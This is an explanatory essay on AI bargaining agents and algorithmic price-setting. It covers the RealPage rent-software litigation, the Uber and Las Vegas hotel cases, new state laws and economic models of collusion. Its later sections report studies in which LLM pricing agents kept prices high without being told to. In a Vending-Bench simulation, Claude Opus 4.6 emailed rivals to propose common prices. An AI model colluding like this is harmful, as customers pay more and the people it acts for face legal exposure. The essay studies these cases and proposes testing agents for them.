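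So that everyone can take part, Krier suggests vouchers for agents, modelled on school vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power. He thinks the cost will soon be trivial and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Agents may be less equal than phones. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, and in Project Deal stronger agents did get better prices. Even with equally good agents, some people would have more to spend than others.

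People with no agent could be left out of the calculation. If ten of the 40 neighbours don't have one, the venue's software counts losses of 600 instead of 800. It would then go ahead with music worth 700, leaving the street 100 worse off overall. Visitors, small children and people who haven't moved in yet are easy to miss in the same way.

Powerful people might also ignore the system. Krier describes a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party and must make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. The billionaire could still bribe an official, and a government could take away rights that people had bargained for, since no higher authority could enforce the deal. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would make such abuses riskier. That depends on courts and voters acting on what the audits find.

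### What the agent knows

An agent can bargain well only if it knows what its principal would accept, and often why. The family's agent knows about the child's asthma, but others might also infer it if they notice that one house asks for unusually high payment to tolerate diesel fumes. Pooling the whole street's prices would hide this better than letting each household post its own.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends them for use on its own site. The borrowed agent is convenient and may work better on that site, but it can steer users towards what suits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that information gathered for one purpose can be used for another, as when an employer offers a lower salary to someone whose shopping suggests that she is pregnant.

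Krier thinks cryptography can let agents combine people's preferences without exposing the underlying data, and sees no fundamentally unsolvable privacy problem. ARIA, however, warns that early versions of these agents could leak information if many people adopt them, and that teaching agents cryptography might help them collude against humans.

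## Rent-setting software and pricing agents: when easier coordination harms outsiders

Krier hopes that thousands of residents could bargain with a factory through their agents and name a single price for its emissions. Rival factories could use the same technology to agree on a price for their goods, and their customers would pay more. Collusion is coordination among competitors that harms outsiders, usually their customers. An intermediary can make collusion easier in much the same way it helps neighbours share a car, because competitors don't have to approach each other or take each other's word.

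The best-documented accusation of this kind is against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage estimates that it controls at least 80% of the American market for commercial software of this type. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. Their account draws on internal documents and sworn testimony, but no trial has tested it, and RealPage denies any wrongdoing.

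### From private leases to recommended rents

The Justice Department's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes how two RealPage products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, arrived at rents. Landlords who used them agreed to share their lease records, which RealPage updated every night. These records showed what each tenant paid after discounts, how long the lease ran and whether it had been renewed. RealPage also collected data from landlords who used its other products, so it had records on more than 16 million apartments, although landlords priced only about 3 million with these two programs.

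1. RealPage trained the newer program's models on millions of leases and applications, so that they could predict supply and demand.
2. For each building, the software picked out similar buildings nearby. It used their private records to estimate the lowest and highest market rent for each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom apartment.
3. Each night, it compared the building's actual leasing with its forecast and recommended a rent for each floor plan. It could recommend an increase just because rivals' rents had gone up, even if the building was filling at the right pace.
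4. Once the property manager had chosen a rent for the floor plan, the software calculated a price for each apartment. This step could also use rivals' data, such as how many of their leases would soon expire.

The software could recommend rents above the market range but never below it. If similar apartments nearby rented for between $1,400 and $1,800, it could recommend more than $1,800, but it would never recommend less than $1,400, however many apartments stood empty.

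Landlords can already see each other's advertised rents but not their discounts, so a landlord with empty apartments might offer a free month to win tenants without its rivals noticing. If rivals can detect the discount and respond quickly, the offer wins fewer tenants and the landlord has less reason to make it. RealPage held landlords' confidential information, as an information escrow does, but it used one landlord's figures to advise that landlord's competitors.

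### How free landlords were to refuse

RealPage (2024) replied that its customers set their own rents, were completely free to reject a recommendation and were never punished for doing so. It also said the software recommended rent decreases as well as increases.

The government's complaint describes a system in which landlords could refuse recommendations, but refusing took more work than accepting. A property manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to give a business reason for each one she didn't accept. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with her could take the matter to her regional manager. Landlords could also let the software accept recommendations automatically, with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week.

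By RealPage's measure, landlords accepted 40–50% of its recommendations for new leases between 2017 and mid-2023. A recommendation counted as accepted if the rent was within 1% of it. More than 85% of rents were within 5% of the recommendation. If a landlord who would have charged $1,500 receives a recommendation of $1,600 and charges $1,560, this counts as a rejection, even though the recommendation raised the rent by $60.

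A rent close to the recommendation doesn't by itself prove that the recommendation influenced the landlord, who might have chosen $1,560 anyway. A better test would compare the rents managers planned to charge before and after they saw the recommendation.

### The government's case and RealPage's reply

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, and that they also agreed with RealPage to use software that aligned their prices. It also alleges that RealPage used its store of private data to maintain a monopoly, since a rival software company would have to collect similar data to compete.

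Each landlord had a separate contract with RealPage, so the government had to explain why these contracts were more than ordinary software purchases. It relied partly on statements by people in the industry. A RealPage vice president told landlords that if enough of them used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Several landlords said they preferred competitors to use it too.

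Some of the evidence involves direct contact between landlords. The complaint alleges that in September 2020 a manager at Camden, a large landlord, asked counterparts at Greystar and LivCor how much they were raising rents for existing tenants, and that after comparing figures, Camden raised one of its limits to match LivCor's gains. Such conversations could support a case against the landlords without any algorithm, but they make it harder to tell how much the software contributed.

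RealPage argues that private data makes its recommendations more accurate and sometimes lower. When it settled with the government, it pointed out that tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent, so software that used only advertised rents could overestimate market rents. This is a reasonable point about accuracy, but it doesn't show that renters gain overall, because a landlord who knows exactly how little its rivals are discounting can also see that it doesn't need to discount.

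### Estimates of the effect on rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) combines data on rents and occupancy in American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 with records of which management companies used pricing software. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings in the same market. Better forecasting could explain this pattern without any collusion.

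To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters respond to prices. They then calculated what landlords would charge if each considered only its own profit, and what they would charge if each also considered the profits of others using the same software. Actual rents fitted the second assumption better. The difference was about $25 a month per apartment.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) built on this approach in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* and reached a higher estimate, an average extra cost of $70 a month in apartments priced with such software. The extra cost was highest in Atlanta, at $181 a month, and totaled an estimated $3.8 billion in 2023.

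Both estimates depend on how readily renters would move to a cheaper building. If renters are less willing to move than the researchers assumed, a landlord acting alone could also charge a high rent, and coordination would explain less of it. Researchers could test this by comparing how rents change under the new limits on RealPage's data in neighbourhoods where many landlords used the software and in similar ones where few did, although RealPage says it began changing its products more than a year before the settlement.

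### What the settlements changed

Under the federal settlement, RealPage can no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a recommended rent, apart from narrow exceptions. It may still train its models on some private data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. If the software can go a certain percentage above the top of the market range, it must also be able to go the same percentage below the bottom, and each landlord chooses that percentage. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years.

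RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the Department of Justice. In comments on the proposed settlement, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked how limits on data would stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level. It also noted the government's own claim that recommendations can raise rents even when landlords don't accept them. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

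The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes another way to pool data. The property manager Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 apartments for many owners, so it could combine their private records without RealPage's help. The proposed settlement would bar Willow Bridge from doing this and from agreeing with a competing manager to use the same pricing software.

Several states kept suing after the federal government settled. RealPage argued that the federal settlement left them nothing to pursue, but a court refused to dismiss their case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (October 2026). Two of the landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each agreed to pay groups of states $7 million. The District of Columbia has its own suit, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords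 Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 landlords and property managers. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). This is less than a tenth of what the White House economists estimated the software cost renters in 2023 alone, although their figure also covered landlords outside the case. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, but the settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their residents.

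### Hubs, spokes and Uber's fares

Competition lawyers call RealPage's alleged system a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common third party without contacting each other directly. The third party is the hub, and its separate agreements with the competitors are the spokes. To prove price-fixing among the competitors, a plaintiff generally must also show a "rim", an understanding that connects them. A court can infer one if, for example, each competitor knew that the others were joining and had little reason to join alone.

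A service that brings strangers together can face the same accusation. In 2015, Spencer Meyer, an Uber passenger, sued Travis Kalanick, the company's co-founder and its chief executive at the time. Uber said its drivers were independent businesses, and Meyer argued that they should therefore compete on price. Instead, they all charged the fare that Uber's algorithm set, including "surge" fares at busy times.

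Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016). He found it plausible that Uber drivers had agreed to the common fares on the understanding that other drivers would do the same. A driver who gave up the freedom to offer discounts would want to know that other drivers could not undercut her.

Uber's common fares spare passengers and drivers from haggling. But if the fare is $20 and a nearby driver would accept $15, the passenger has no way to get the lower price. Uber could allow some price competition without haggling by setting a maximum fare and letting drivers choose a discount in advance.

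No court decided whether the fares were illegal. Meyer had accepted Uber's terms when he signed up, so the case went to private arbitration, and the arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020. The same legal question could arise for pooled rides.

### Why the Las Vegas case failed

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests accused several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating room prices by using the same pricing software. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the decision in August 2025. According to Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back In The Fight*, RealPage's side cites the ruling as a sign that rent-setting software is lawful too.

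The hotels had started using the software at different times over about ten years, which made a joint plan less likely. They were free to reject its recommendations. Most importantly, the guests had not plausibly alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data to advise their rivals. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other and argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with the software company had reduced competition. The judges rejected that argument too.

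In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw let most of the renters' claims go ahead. He said that RealPage, unlike the hotels' supplier in the Las Vegas dispute, used "a melting pot of confidential competitor information". But he declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, which is how courts treat ordinary price-fixing agreements. The renters would therefore have had to show that it did more harm than good.

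The two cases therefore differ in whether private data was pooled, not in freedom to refuse, which both sets of customers had. Uber's case depended instead on the fact that drivers who used the app could not charge a different fare.

### New laws on pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, adds rules on pricing software to the state's antitrust law. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition covers public as well as private data, and it includes methods that don't use a computer.

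The law forbids people to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting a price that the algorithm recommends. It doesn't otherwise ban these algorithms. The law also makes it easier to begin an antitrust case in California's courts, because a plaintiff still has to describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible but no longer has to rule out the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

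New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes further. It covers software that collects data on rents, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the data with an algorithm and recommends rents or other terms. A company may not knowingly or recklessly use such software to help landlords avoid competing, and landlords may not knowingly or recklessly use its recommendations to set rents.

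| Rule | Competitors' data covered | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal settlement with RealPage | Private | Using the data to calculate rents, with limited exceptions |
| California's AB 325 | Private or public | Illegal agreements that use a common algorithm, and coercing people to adopt its prices |
| New York's rental law | Private or public | Software that combines landlords' data and recommends rents |

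RealPage sued to block New York's law, arguing that the US Constitution protects its recommendations as speech. It won a preliminary injunction, and Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state has asked the court to reconsider.

A program that reads rivals' advertisements every hour could discourage rent cuts without seeing any private leases, because if a landlord cut its advertised rent, rivals would match it before it gained many tenants. The federal settlement allows this use of public data. Banning it would also prohibit software that does what a careful landlord could do by hand, such as checking listings before setting a rent.

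### Collusion without a hub

Competitors can keep prices high without sharing data or even a supplier. Economists often study this with two sellers who each have a cost of 1 per unit. If seller *i* charges *p*ᵢ and its rival charges *p*ⱼ, seller *i*'s share of customers is

*e*^(4(2 − *p*ᵢ)) / (*e*^(4(2 − *p*ᵢ)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*ⱼ)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents a customer's option to buy nothing. When each seller maximizes only its own profit, both charge about 1.47. They would earn the most together by charging about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, the profits are as follows.

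| What the sellers do | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge the high price | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| A undercuts B's high price | 41.2 | 20.1 | 84 |

The sellers face a social dilemma, but a game-theoretic mediator that got them to cooperate would be running a cartel. Customers are better off if the sellers fail to cooperate, because at the high price 21 customers stop buying and the rest pay more.

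The sellers may not need a mediator if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the competitive price ever after. Undercutting gains a seller 7.5 once and then costs it 11.4 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at *d* times the previous round's, undercutting doesn't pay when

7.5 ≤ 11.4 × *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.40

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple pricing programs could learn to behave much like colluding firms. Two programs that started with no knowledge of the market set prices by trial and error, and typically ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the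 high price.

Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would ruin a real shop. They also learned by playing against each other in a market that never changed. Language models don't need so much practice because their training already covers some of how businesses compete.

### Two prompts for a pricing agent

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices, sales and profits and could leave notes for itself, but the copies couldn't exchange messages. The researchers instructed each copy to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention colluding.

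The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. One stressed that the agent should do nothing to undermine its profits. The other added a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war.

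Neither version of the instructions would look suspicious to a business owner. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to protect long-run profits may not know that this leads to higher prices than a reminder about sales would. A court would also struggle to find an agreement, because the owners never made one. American law generally allows competitors to keep prices high if each does so independently.

### How fragile the collusion is

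Two identical agents in an unchanging market are an easy case for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were less alike. Matched agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. Adding competitors or pairing a language model with a simpler learning program also broke up the collusion. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one did not break it up, because one became the leader and the other the follower.

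Collusion also depends on the type of program. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared simple programs like those in the 2020 study with more modern learning methods. The simple programs colluded more, and some of the modern ones set prices close to the competitive level. High prices in one simulation are therefore weak evidence about pricing software in general.

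In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language models played several buyers and sellers. The sellers were more inclined to collude when they could message each other, and pressure from a superior also affected their behavior.

An agent may even propose a cartel itself. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors to suggest common prices, and celebrated when they raised theirs. The emails would make evidence of an agreement easy to find.

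Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and customers who can go elsewhere, which make it harder to collude by watching prices alone. But many sellers may use the same few models, which would make them more like the identical agents in these experiments. A company or regulator could test a pricing agent before it is deployed by running it against a copy of itself and against different agents, and measuring how far prices rise above the competitive level. The test should cover several wordings of the instructions, since an agent may pass with one and fail with another.

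### Telling helpful coordination from collusion

Four questions help to separate a useful intermediary from a harmful one. They are a practical guide rather than a statement of the law.

- Who is outside the deal, and do they pay for it?
- Are the parties rivals who would otherwise compete for the same customers, workers or suppliers?
- Whose private data does the intermediary combine, and who gets the benefit of it?
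- Can people decline, including those outside the arrangement?

| Arrangement | Outsiders who may pay | Are the parties rivals? | Private data pooled? | Freedom to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpool line | Bus and train operators | No | No | Either side can wait for the next car |
| Uber's common fares | Passengers | Yes, if drivers are independent businesses | Not the main issue | Drivers can leave but can't charge less |
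| Las Vegas hotel software | Hotel guests | Yes | Not plausibly alleged | Hotels can reject a price |
| RealPage, as the government alleged | Renters | Yes | Yes | Landlords can refuse, with some effort |

The first two questions matter most. Almost every deal affects someone outside it. A carpool line, for example, costs the train operator some fares, but its riders and drivers are not competitors agreeing to charge more. When rivals coordinate at their customers' expense, there is reason to look closely at the data and at how freely people can refuse.

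Refusing one landlord doesn't help a renter much if the others nearby use the same software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reports. The share of a local market that an intermediary covers is therefore a good guide to whether outsiders can, in practice, refuse the terms it helps set.

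These questions won't catch every case. Two copies of GPT-4 can keep prices high by tracking each other's prices, without pooling private data and with each free to charge less at any time. For such agents, testing the prices they set is more useful than asking about their contracts.

### Buyers who bargain through one agent

Buyers can also coordinate. Suppose 50 households on a rural road ask one AI agent to buy their heating oil. The supplier saves money by filling every tank in one trip, and it shares part of the saving through a lower price. The households were never business rivals, the supplier can refuse the order, and any household can buy its own oil instead. The arrangement is clearly acceptable, even though the supplier might have earned more from 50 separate customers.

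It is different if the buyers are rival companies, such as canneries that buy fruit from local growers. Suppose a tonne of fruit is worth $300 to a cannery. Growing the first tonne costs $100, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the one before. If the canneries compete, they bid the price up to $300 and buy 200 tonnes.

Now suppose one agent buys for all of them. If it buys *Q* tonnes, it has to pay about 100 + *Q* for each, so the canneries' total gain is

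(300 − 100 − *Q*) × *Q*

This is highest at 100 tonnes, where the price is $200. The canneries gain $10,000 and the growers lose $15,000. The other $5,000 is the value lost because fruit worth growing is not grown. Even an agent that bargained brilliantly could do little for the growers, because they would have no other buyer.

The amount bought can help show whether joint buying harms sellers. The households' agent lowers the price by making delivery cheaper, so the households buy as much oil as before or more, whereas the canneries' agent lowers the price by buying less. Rival employers could lower wages in the same way as the canneries if they let one hiring agent decide what to offer.

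American regulators once told hospitals and other health-care providers that they would not normally object to joint buying if the group bought less than 35% of the product sold in its market and each member spent less than 20% of its revenue on the product. The first limit leaves sellers enough other buyers. The second makes it harder for rivals to use shared costs to coordinate their own prices. The regulators withdrew the guidance in 2023, but the reasoning still applies.

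A popular shopping agent could exceed such a limit without anyone planning a buyers' cartel. If half the customers in a town used the same company's agent, a small shop could hardly refuse to deal with it. The agent would also learn the lowest price each shop had accepted and could use it in the next negotiation. Keeping each customer's negotiations separate would limit this, as the Willow Bridge settlement does by keeping different owners' rents apart. But customers might object, because pooling the information gets them lower prices.
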